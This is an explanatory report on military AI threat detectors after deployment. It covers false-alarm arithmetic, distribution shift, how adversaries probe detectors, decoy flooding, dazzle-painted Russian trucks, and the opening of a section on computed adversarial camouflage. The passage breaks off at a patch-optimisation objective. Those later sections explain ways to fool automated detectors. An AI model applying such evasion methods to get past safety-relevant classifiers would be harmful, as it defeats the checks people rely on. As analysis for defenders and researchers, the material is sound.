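# Military threat-detection AI after deployment: adversary adaptation, new threats, security incidents and audits

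## What a military threat detector does and how its errors are measured

A military threat detector is a machine-learning model that takes data from a sensor, such as a camera, radar or microphone, and reports which objects in the data are threats, with a confidence score for each. Armed forces use detectors to find vehicles and launchers in satellite images, trucks in video from attack drones, and drones flying towards a city. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) traces the idea to the Cold War, when American photo interpreters first looked to computers for help with satellite film. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, calls the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s brittle because changes in weather, lighting or terrain disrupted it. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply deep learning to target recognition, because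 drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Armed forces have since used detectors in wars in Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Iran.

Adversaries can study a deployed detector and change what they do to make it fail. They can also field weapons that its developers never had pictures of. How much harm this does depends on where the detector sits in the chain from sensor to decision, and on how often it makes errors when nobody is trying to fool it.

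### One detection, from sensor to decision

Radar often misses the Shahed, the attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, when it flies in low at night. Ukraine listens for it with Sky Fortress, a network of mobile phones with microphones. DSIAC's *What is an acoustic drone detection system?* (2025), an explainer from a US defence information centre, describes how systems of this type work. Each sensor sends a server its identity, its coordinates and the time it picked up a sound. A model compares the sound with patterns from labelled recordings and gives it a score, high if it resembles a drone's motor and blades and low if it resembles a bird or a plane. If the score is above a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the server combines reports from several sensors to calculate a position and passes it on. In Ukraine, the position goes to mobile gun crews, who follow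 the drone's flight path on a tablet and shoot at it, according to remarks by General James Hecker of the US Air Force reported by ITC.ua.

Satellite imagery goes through the same steps more slowly, and commercial products show what the threshold does. Planet, a company that sells satellite images and detections drawn from them, gives each detection a score between 0.3 and 1, so customers never see candidates that score below 0.3. In a demonstration by the mapping-software company Esri, a model tracking aircraft at San Diego's airport reported an aircraft with a score of 0.35, but the analyst who checked the image found a boat in the bay. A threshold of 0.4 would have removed that false detection, along with any real aircraft that scored below 0.4.

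A detector's confidence score measures how well an input fits patterns in the model, so reading it as the probability that the detector is right can lead to serious errors. An input can fit those patterns almost perfectly and still be something else. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) gave a common image-recognition model a photograph of a Georgetown University building, which it labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes to the image that a person would hardly notice, the model labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Pierson adds that American intelligence agencies have little doctrine for how analysts should use confidence scores, which is one reason they resort to checking everything by hand.

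### What the software does and what a person decides

The threat detector performs the first step of targeting in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for AI-assisted targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. Analysts review the labels. A user then selects a target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the attack. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system, adds that between detection and attack, soldiers also locate the target, filter the list down to lawful targets, rank them and assign them to firing units.

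US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average shows the pace that human review has to keep. It does not measure how long anyone looked at each yellow box, because many teams shared the work and planners may have prepared part of the target list beforehand.

An earlier strike shows why detection and decision need separate names. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.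 If his account is right, the software worked as designed when it detected the vehicle, but that detection could not establish whether the people inside were a threat.

The division of work between operator and software is harder to determine for the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine flies against Russian supply trucks. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) relays an account from Ukraine's defence ministry, in which an operator flies the drone to a target area and onboard software then navigates, recognises military equipment in the video, places a tracking marker on it and steers the final dive. The account does not specify at what point the operator approves the target. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics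 Deep Behind The Lines*, that the software can recognise and attack a target without the operator, but that the unit's policy leaves the decision to strike to a person. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. A source close to the Hornet's manufacturer similarly told Janes (2026) that the software on the company's smaller Bumblebee drone identifies targets and the operator chooses among them.

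All of these speakers have reasons to stress human control. The officer's statement is the most informative because the officer concedes the capability. Only a rule keeps the person in the chain, and a commander can change that rule without modifying the drone. According to a defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

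Counter-drone systems divide the work in other ways. Sky Fortress only warns and tracks, and a gun crew does the shooting. The Smart Shooter, a rifle sight on which US troops train, leaves recognition to the person and uses a computer to time the shot. In *Drone busting*, Lange (2025) writes that the shooter picks out a drone, locks the sight on it and squeezes the trigger, but the weapon fires only when its computer calculates a good chance of a hit.

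### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a detector's errors. The detection rate is the share of real threats that the detector reports; the rest are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the detector reports as threats. Figures from the field rarely match either definition. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NSATU, NATO's assistance and training command for Ukraine, puts the Sky Fortress acoustic network at about 14,000 sensors and cites one case in which Ukrainian forces intercepted 80 of 84 drones. The resulting 95% is an interception rate, which depends on the guns as well as the microphones. It also comes from a single attack and does not account for false alarms.

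False alarms matter because harmless objects far outnumber threats. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicle-like objects, of which 20 are threats, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It reports 18 of the threats and misses 2. It also reports 1% of the 9,980 harmless objects, or about 100. The analyst therefore receives about 118 alarms, and only about 15% of them are real threats.

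Nothing is broken in this example. Harmless objects outnumber threats by 499 to 1, so a small share of the one group swamps a large share of the other. In general, if *p* is the share of threats among all objects, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

In the example, *p* is 0.002. If a developer tests the same detector on a collection in which half the objects are threats, *p* is 0.5 and 99% of the alarms are real. Even if the developer reports that figure honestly, it will mislead anyone who expects it to hold in the field. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The detector in the example classifies 99% of the 10,000 objects correctly, while a device that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8% correctly and find no threats.

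Raising the threshold reduces false alarms. The next table shows results at different thresholds for the same 10,000 objects. The rates are again invented, but the pattern holds for any real detector whose scores for threats and harmless objects overlap.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Threats reported | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
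| Low | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 18 | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 14 | 6 | 10 | 58% |

A detector can give similar scores to a truck that looks a little like a launcher and a launcher that is half hidden or badly lit. Where these scores overlap, raising the alert threshold discards real threats along with false alarms, and lowering it brings both back. Reducing both errors at once requires a better model, a better sensor or a second source of information.

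Where to put the cut depends on the job. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, recommends tuning for the mission: a system that helps to fix and attack targets may need most of its alarms to be real, even if it misses more, while a surveillance system may need to miss as little as possible. (Engineers call the share of alarms that are real "precision" and the detection rate "recall".)

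Human review can catch false alarms but not missed threats. An analyst who goes through the 118 alarms can throw out most of the 100 false ones. The 2 missed threats raise no alarm, so the analyst never reviews them. For the same reason, a force in the field can count how many of its alarms turned out to be real, but it cannot work out its detection rate unless somebody knows where all the threats were, as testers do on a range. The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that review has further limits in reconnaissance, because the volume of data may leave no time for a person to look at the evidence, and a sensor that does part of the processing on board may not keep the original image.

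### Training data and distribution shift

Developers train a detector on many labelled examples, such as images marked as containing a tank or a tractor. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the algorithm itself learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label. Lohn stresses that training cannot separate the patterns developers want from those that merely happen to be in the data. If nearly every military truck in the training data is forest green, the detector learns to treat green as evidence of a military truck.

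Harmless training examples matter as much as threats. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, which must not mistake school buses for them. Pierson also makes this point and adds that attack decisions require finer labels than analysis does. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while an officer choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Such labels are hard to get and go out of date as an opponent modifies equipment. Secrecy rules often prevent developers from getting the images they need to update them.

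Once in use, the model scores live data on the assumption that they resemble its training data, though Lohn describes them only as "hopefully similar". Any difference between the two is called a distribution shift, whatever its cause. The National Academies give the examples of a model trained without images from freezing weather, dirt building up on a lens, slow changes in a landscape, and an update to the sensor's software. Many of these shifts are gradual, which makes them hard to notice. In the extreme case, the detector meets an object unlike anything in its training data. It still produces a score, because models cannot reliably detect that an input is unfamiliar, though researchers have built methods intended to do so.

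### White-box and black-box access

How easily an opponent can exploit these weaknesses depends partly on what the opponent knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can calculate how each change to an image would affect the score, while one with black-box access can only observe what the detector does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and black-box attackers as having little or no knowledge of it. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may know, for example, the model's design but not its parameters. White-box attacks assume a great deal of knowledge, and NIST explains that researchers study them mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

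NIST's black-box attacker may be able to submit inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer of an online service can. A truck driver under a drone learns much less, because he can observe only which trucks the drone hits. But keeping a model secret does not fully protect it. The National Academies judged that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with ordinary protections, but noted that an opponent can develop an attack on a model that is easy to obtain and transfer it to one that is not.

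### Ordinary error, deliberate attack and new threats

A detector may miss a military truck because fog blurred the image, because the crew covered the truck with a pattern computed to defeat the detector, or because the truck is a new model that was not in the training images. The record contains only a low score or nothing, so it looks the same in each case.

The National Academies use one term, "AI corruption", for deliberate manipulation and for accidents such as heavy rain on a sensor. That suits a tester who wants to know whether performance has dropped. A force that must decide what to do about the drop needs to keep the causes apart, because they behave differently afterwards:

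- **Ordinary error** includes the misses and false alarms that a detector produces under natural conditions. More images taken in fog will reduce the misses in fog, and the fog will not react.
- **A deliberate attack** comes from someone who watches the result and can try again. The attacker may alter the scene, interfere with the sensor or the software, or corrupt the training data before the detector enters service, which is called poisoning. A repair that works today gives the attacker a reason to look for another way in.
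- **A new threat** is missing from the training data, and nobody need have intended to deceive. An enemy may choose a new drone for its range or its price, and it may slip past a detector by accident. The defender's first problem is to get examples of it.

Distribution shift can occur under all three headings, so finding a shift does not identify the cause. For example, Russian forces in Ukraine have deliberately painted stripes on trucks, and if the stripes fool detectors, they do so by making the trucks look unlike the training images. To tell an attack from bad luck, investigators need evidence about the object and the people who prepared it, which the detector's scores do not contain.

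### Why a test result describes the past

NIST notes that developers usually test a model before they deploy it, using examples kept out of the training data. If a detector finds 18 of the 20 threats in such a test, its measured detection rate is 90%, but its true rate for threats of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A larger test narrows this range, but even a very large test may not show how well the detector will find future threats that differ from those in the test.

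That gap is often tolerable in civilian use, because conditions change for reasons unrelated to the detector. Danks argues that a military user cannot count on this. Fooling a model deliberately takes effort, so it is rare in everyday life, but armed forces use detectors where an adversary controls much of the scene and has the time and motive to arrange it.

An example with invented figures shows how much an opponent can gain without sophisticated techniques. Suppose 90% of the threats in a test are in the open, where the detector finds 98% of them, and 10% are under netting, where it finds 18%. The overall detection rate is 90%. If the opponent then puts every vehicle under netting, the rate falls to 18%, even though the model has not changed and the test was sound. In the area with 10,000 objects, true alarms fall from 18 to about 4, while false alarms stay at 100. An average over past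 cases is of little use to a defender once the opponent can choose the cases, because the opponent will look for those where the detector does worst.

Testers can anticipate some of this. A January 2023 Pentagon directive calls for testing autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". A test with netted vehicles would have exposed the weakness in the example. But testers can only try the tactics they think of, and the National Academies found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones.

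## How an adversary learns about a deployed detector and adapts to it

An adversary adapts to a deployed detector by repeatedly observing what the detector does, inferring what it responds to, changing something, and checking whether the change helped. The defender also observes the adversary's changes, such as new paint on a truck, and adapts in turn. In a report on deception in the war in Ukraine, the think tank New America lists a faster "adaptation battle" among the trends changing how armies deceive each other.

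Events in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in 2026 followed most of the loop in which an adversary learns about a detector, adapts to it and checks the result. On 6 July a Russian Molniya attack drone killed three people near a gas station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones in the attack carried cameras and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for contacting an operator, and that Ukrainian officials believe onboard software selected the final target. The computer was not encrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images that helped the drone navigate and read code that showed what kinds of object its developers had trained it to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives propane tanks as an example, and reports that defenders in the city have propped plastic sheeting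 at odd angles around them to throw off image recognition. It does not report whether the sheeting works or whether the code prompted it. Checking the result is usually the slow part of the loop, because defenders have to wait for more attacks to learn whether a disguise works.

### What an adversary can find out

If the captors of a drone recover its model's parameters in a form they can run, they have white-box access and can test disguises in a laboratory. Published accounts of the Molniya describe only readable maps and a readable list of target types, which amounts to gray-box knowledge. A city can still use the list to decide which objects to disguise first.

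Russia seems to have learned less from Ukraine's Hornet drones. *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* (Euromaidan Press, May 2026) relays a report that Russian forces captured a Hornet and took it apart but did not get the software that makes it work. Ukraine would like this to be true, and the article does not explain how anyone outside Russia could know it.

An adversary can narrow its search for a countermeasure by examining a detector's hardware, even without access to the software. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) draws on Russian studies of Hornet debris, which describe two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one facing down, that pick up targets from an average of 300 to 500 metres. The type of camera matters when choosing a disguise, because paint changes what a daytime camera records but may change very little in a thermal image. The same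 Russian sources mention trials of a thermal camera on the Hornet in early spring 2026, so what an adversary learns from debris can go out of date.

Ukraine uses thousands of Hornets, as Rozouvan reported, and cannot prevent Russia from capturing some of them. Russia has the same problem. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*, a Ukrainian battalion was able to study a small Russian drone with automatic guidance for the last stage of its attack because Ukrainian jamming had brought it down before it reached and locked on to a target.

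An enemy that steals a model gets white-box access without having to recover any wreckage. With a copy taken from a developer's or contractor's network, it could privately test thousands of disguises before painting any trucks. Stolen training images would help less directly, but they would show which vehicles, seasons and viewing angles the developers had covered poorly.

An enemy who can neither capture nor steal the model can use a stand-in, either a public model or a similar one it trains itself. The enemy then has white-box access to the stand-in but not to the real detector, so any weakness it finds helps only if the real detector shares it. Russia is well placed to build a good stand-in for the Hornet's software, which was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*. The Russian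 army owns that equipment and can film it from the same heights. A model trained on such film would differ from the Hornet's but might well share some of its weaknesses.

The easiest way for an adversary to learn about a detector is to notice which vehicles get struck. This is the least informative kind of black-box access, because an observer on the ground sees only the combined result of the software, the operator, the weather and luck. Shumlianskyi relays a report from the Russian side that in some cases a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, which suggested that the crews who shoot at drones might be on its list of priority targets. But Shumlianskyi also writes that the operator sees on-screen prompts about detected objects and decides which one to attack. The switch to infantry may therefore have been the operator's choice, in which case an observer would learn nothing about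 the detector from it.

Strikes also reveal only slowly whether a countermeasure works. In an invented example, 100 plain trucks and 100 trucks painted with stripes use the same road, and drones hit 20 of the plain ones and 12 of the striped ones. The striped trucks were hit two fifths less often, but if the stripes had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 400 trucks of each kind and the same hit rates, that would fall to about one time in 400. A commander who is losing 20 trucks in every 100 is unlikely to wait for the larger sample, so armies will probably adopt and drop countermeasures before anyone knows whether they work.

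An army can learn about a deployed detector faster by provoking a reaction. Reuters' *Russia's innovative drone tactics target Ukraine's air defences* (2024) cites a Ukrainian intelligence official who said Russia had used cheap foam and plywood drones in five attacks within two to three weeks. The drones served as decoys, but Russia also used them to locate air defences and film damage. Sending an object into an enemy's defences and recording what happens is the closest battlefield equivalent to giving a model an input and reading its output.

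### Hiding, disguise, decoys and false alarms

Much of what Russian forces have done to protect their supplies would also work against a human observer. The Insider's *Russian forces hide fuel in milk tankers and jam Starlink*, which relays Reuters reporting from July 2026, lists camouflaged shelters, abandoned buildings, farms and civilian gas stations as storage sites. To move supplies, Russian forces use small convoys, secondary roads, ordinary cars and motorcycles. These changes in movement make it less likely that a drone is watching the right road, though a truck it does see is no harder to recognise. They also replace trucks with vehicles that a detector trained on trucks may ignore.

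Disguising a vehicle as a civilian one works on people and software in the same way. Fakti.bg's *Because of Ukrainian drones*, a longer version of the Reuters report, reports that Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian regiment commander, said his forces had hit water tankers that burned because they were full of petrol, and milk trucks that were carrying diesel. The disguise sometimes fails, then, but how often it succeeds is unknown because the tankers that get through are not counted. Retraining the detector on more images does little to help. A detector that gives a disguised tanker a low score has correctly classified what is visible, and one trained to report such tankers would also report those carrying milk. To separate them, the defender needs other information, such as where the tanker loaded.

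Stripes on a truck make it more conspicuous to a person and, if they work, less recognisable to a model. They can protect the truck even where a person approves each strike, provided that software scans the video first, because the operator gets no prompt about a truck the software misses. If a person watches the video from the start, the stripes make the truck easier to spot.

Decoys, by contrast, give the detector something false to report. Some are very simple. RFE/RL notes that Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles on to empty concrete. Such an outline might fool software or a hurried analyst working from a single overhead image, but not someone who compared it with pictures from other angles.

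The decoys that Russia flies at Ukrainian cities are designed to fool radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two of them, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a reflector that strengthens a small object's radar echo, so they resemble an armed Shahed closely enough for defenders to treat them as a threat. The lens fools radar operators as well as any software that analyses the radar data. It does not change the sound of the engine or how the decoy looks on camera, so a defence that combines sensors has a better chance of telling decoys from armed drones.

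Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 investigation, found that engineers at a factory in Alabuga, in central Russia, were building hundreds of decoys to overwhelm Ukrainian defences. ABC News' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* quoted a person with knowledge of the production, who said the plant was then making about 40 unarmed drones and about 10 armed ones a day. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones launched at Ukraine.

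Flooding can defeat a detector without lowering its detection rate. In the earlier example of an area with 10,000 objects, an analyst received 118 alarms, 18 of them real. If the enemy adds 200 decoys and the detector reports 90% of them, the same rate as for real threats, the analyst receives 298 alarms, of which 6% are real. An analyst who has time to check only 118 of them, in no particular order, will reach about 7 of the 18 real threats. The detection rate is still 90%, but most of the threats the detector found go unexamined. Raising the threshold does not solve this, because good decoys score as high as real threats.

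The harm grows if operators stop trusting the alarms. Someone who has checked 50 alarms and found three threats has a good reason to check the next 50 less carefully. Once operators dismiss alarms without looking, they miss even the threats the detector correctly flags, and the enemy can send fewer decoys and still benefit until operators start checking again.

Flooding a defense with decoys can also cost the attacker more than the defender. Maurin puts a Russian decoy at under $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so shooting down decoys with missiles costs the defender far more than the attacker. But Ukraine now has the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs about $2,500. If one or two Stings bring down a decoy, the defender spends less than the attacker did, and the decoy is useful only for taking up the defender's time and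 attention.

### The tyres and the striped trucks

Russia was trying to confuse image-matching weapons well before it painted trucks. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) dates the first tyres on Russian bombers and strike aircraft to around August 2023. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. TWZ, which published Newdick's article, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare camera images with stored ones.

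In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought up the tyres in a discussion of AI and said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top of its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of the Russian motive. But in the remarks he quotes, Moore was only describing how models behave. She gave no figures and did not describe a Ukrainian weapon that had missed a bomber because of tyres.

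Striped Russian trucks appeared in the last days of May 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* relays a 30 May report of a single KamAZ truck in black and white stripes. By 1 June Newdick had pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks in two designs, one with broadly straight zebra lines and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both designs covered most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres.

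The paint resembles the "dazzle" schemes that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917, which made it hard for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's course and speed. The comparison has misled some commentary, because paint meant to defeat a truck detector would have a different purpose, which is to remove the patterns that the model associates with trucks.

The dates give little support to RFE/RL's suggestion that the swirls may have been the next step after the stripes, which would make them an example of the loop. Both designs were in circulation within days of the first report, probably before Ukraine could have retrained a model on the stripes and certainly before Russia could have noticed the result. The designs may simply have come from two workshops trying different ideas.

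Photographs show the paint, but its purpose has to be inferred, though from good evidence. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, and cites another who named the Hornet. James Patton Rogers, who studies drone warfare at Cornell University, said the reason was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". None of these people speaks for the Russian army. But the paint makes trucks easier for people to see, which is hard to explain in any other way, and it appeared when Hornets were destroying trucks far behind the front.

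Informed people disagree about whether the paint works. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that it may be more effective than many realise. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) gives his reason: striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may fail to recognise one. One of the Russian bloggers doubted that breaking up a truck's silhouette would affect modern algorithms, and said that only combat would show whether it did. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, argued that the paint will probably do little once a striped truck is in a drone operator's sights, and that an operator using a thermal camera might not even notice it.

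Some of this disagreement arises because the claims concern different situations. Defense Express is right about a person who already has the truck in view, while Humphreys is talking about software that has yet to find it. Newdick makes the same distinction when he suggests the paint is meant to work during the drone's search, before the final attack. Brave1's assurance that a person authorises every strike does not settle the matter, because that person can only approve a strike on a truck that someone or some software has already found.

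It is still uncertain which type of camera Hornet drones use. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, told Modern Ghana that stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the effect also depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat that a truck gives off. If the Russian studies of Hornet debris are right and most Hornets carry daytime cameras, Marijan's objection is weaker.

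Ukrainian officials have responded confidently but have given no data. "This will not prevent us in any way from burning this equipment," said Kolesnyk, the regiment commander, according to UNITED24 Media (2026). A Brave1 spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics. In an article from The Economist that Infobae carried in Spanish, Brave1 said that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia. Officials would have reason to say this even if the paint worked, because admitting it would encourage Russia to paint more trucks.

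Strike counts cannot show whether the paint works. Euromaidan Press reports that the mapper Clément Molin, working from official videos, counted 600 Russian cargo trucks destroyed or damaged in June 2026 and another 240 in the first week of July, a rise from 20 a day to 34. The paint did not stop the campaign, but Ukraine was also flying more drones. Vesti.bg cites a Telegraph report that such mid-range strikes had already quadrupled between February and May. Molin's count does not separate painted trucks from plain ones. It also relies on videos of successful attacks, so it omits any striped truck that a drone flew past without reporting. A useful test would run the Hornet's software on footage of striped and plain trucks, filmed from the same distances in the same light. Ukraine could run this test but has strong reasons to keep the result secret.

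Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because Ukraine will retrain its detectors on thousands of images of painted trucks, Russia will change the paint, and the cycle will repeat. Newdick points out that a drone's developers could even train it to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that aggressive training on a pattern may lead a detector to report a similar logo on a civilian vehicle. Some Russian drones now have similar paint too, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

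### How much the defender loses while it catches up

A small model shows what decides this race. Suppose the enemy changes its pattern every *T* days, and the defender needs *L* days after each change to retrain the detector and get the new version into service. During those *L* days the detector is exposed. It is therefore exposed for a share *L*/*T* of the time, or all of the time if *L* is as long as *T* or longer. If the detector misses a share *m* of threats normally and a larger share *M* while exposed, then

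average share missed = *m* + (*M* − *m*) × *L*/*T*, with *L*/*T* counted as at most 1.

In a hypothetical case, a detector misses 10% of threats normally and 60% when exposed. The enemy introduces a new pattern every 30 days (*T*) and the defender takes 10 days to retrain (*L*), so the detector is exposed a third of the time and misses about 27% of threats on average. Neither side publishes its real figures, but the model shows that the defender's speed matters only relative to the enemy's. Brave1's statement that Ukraine adapts faster than Russia means that *L* is shorter than *T*. Even if that is true, the loss can be large. In the example, the defender works three times as fast as the enemy and still misses nearly three times as many threats as it would without the paint.

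In the model, the enemy repaints every vehicle at once, retraining fully repairs the detector, and traffic is the same every day. The next table changes one thing at a time, and all its numbers are also hypothetical.

| Change to the example | Average share missed |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| The enemy changes pattern every 10 days | 60% |
| Only 30% of vehicles get the new pattern | 15% |
| Retraining brings misses down only to 20% | 33% |
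| After retraining, the paint gives vehicles away and misses fall to 5% | 23% |
| Half of all traffic moves during the exposed days | 35% |

Partial repainting is probably the most realistic of these, since the published pictures show only some trucks with stripes. It protects fewer vehicles, but it may also make *L* longer, because examples of a rare pattern take longer to collect. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, told Modern Ghana that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had seen enough painted trucks. Computer time is only a small part of *L*, because somebody has to notice the new pattern, gather and label the images, train and test the model, and load it onto the drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in 2025 that machine-learning drones still needed people to modify and train their models for new environments.

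The last row of the table matters most to a defender, because an enemy who knows that a new pattern works best in its first days can save its most important convoys for those days. The average over days then understates the loss, because the threats no longer arrive evenly.

The model also treats *T* as fixed, although a sensible enemy would keep a pattern while it worked and change it after the defender had caught up. Suppose the enemy needs *D* days after that point to notice its losses rising and repaint its trucks. Then *T* equals *L* + *D*, and the exposed share becomes *L*/(*L* + *D*). With *L* at 10 and *D* at 20, the result is the same as in the example. But if the defender cuts *L* to 5, average misses fall to 20%, compared with about 18% under a fixed 30-day schedule, because the enemy now changes pattern every 25 days. Faster retraining still helps, but slightly less than the fixed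 schedule suggests. The defender also gains by hiding the detector's recovery, which makes *D* longer. Since strikes are such noisy evidence, *D* may be long even if the defender does nothing.

New patterns may also become less effective, since a detector trained on stripes and swirls might cope better with a third design. Newdick thinks it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns, and cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend enormous effort for very little gain if another pattern then appeared. Costs still favour the painter. Marijan calls the paint relatively quick and cheap, and painting a truck, unlike retraining a detector, doesn't require thousands of labelled images.

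### Deceiving the whole chain

Paint and tyres are meant to fool one model that processes one kind of image. Édouard Maurin argued in October 2026 that armies should now aim their deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, and at the speed at which it produces decisions. He wants every level of an army, from a section of a few soldiers up to a corps, to coordinate its decoys, fake movements and misleading signals with what its real forces are doing. This matters because a defender who combines sensors can catch a trick that works on only one of them. A dummy vehicle that also gives off heat and radio signals in the right place is harder to dismiss than a painted outline.

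Maurin's evidence comes from a night in January 2025, when he was working in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. The Ukrainians did not know whether Russian troops had taken a certain trench, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and a third, unarmed person coming out of a bunker to check the position. The false call revealed who held the trench, and was the same kind of probe as the foam drones that Russia sends to locate air defences.

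Maurin acknowledges that the deception fooled human listeners. He writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and that not every targeting chain is automated. He also discloses a commercial interest in the proposal, as he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signatures of military units. He suggests judging any deception by whether the enemy spends more on engaging a decoy than the decoy cost, and by whether the deception gains freedom of action.

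Maurin expects a new false signature to fool a classifier during a "window of first exposure", after which a system trained on confirmed examples will label it as fake. This window is the *L* of the model above, so his decoys would have to keep changing just as the paint does. He adds that even a failed decoy will use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before the chain rejects it, and he describes this too as a hypothesis. The claim about attention is plausible wherever people check alarms, for the reason given in the flooding example. The claim about capacity is weaker because many image detectors process the whole frame whatever it contains, so a decoy that scores below the threshold takes up almost no extra capacity or attention.

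## Visual patterns computed to defeat a detector, and how well they work outdoors

An adversarial pattern is a printed or painted pattern computed with the help of a model to make a detector miss or misread the object carrying it. Ordinary camouflage works on any observer because it matches an object to its background or breaks up its outline. Improvised paint, which the stripes on Russian trucks appear to be, relies on somebody's guess about what will confuse software. To make an adversarial pattern, a computer instead works out which small changes would lower a model's confidence score, makes them, and repeats this thousands of times.

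A pattern computed to defeat a detector can look like ordinary camouflage. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB computed clothing patterns that resemble angular "splinter" camouflage. Each pattern has 256 cells in colours from a camouflage palette, and the computer could only move the cells. The researchers put the patterns on rendered images of people and ran YOLOv10, a common detector, on the images. They measured its average precision, a standard score that rewards a detector for finding objects and avoiding false alarms, where 100% is perfect. With one palette, the score was 70% when the cells were in random positions and 26% when the computer had chosen the positions. The colours and the number of cells were the same, so the arrangement caused the drop. An officer who finds an odd pattern on a captured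 truck therefore cannot tell by looking whether anyone computed it, and would have to run a detector on the pattern and on a shuffled version of it.

### The objective, term by term

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used an objective that Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had already applied to images of cars from above. The computer searches for the pattern *P* that makes this sum as small as possible:

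average of the highest object score + *a* × *N*(*P*) + *b* × *V*(*P*)

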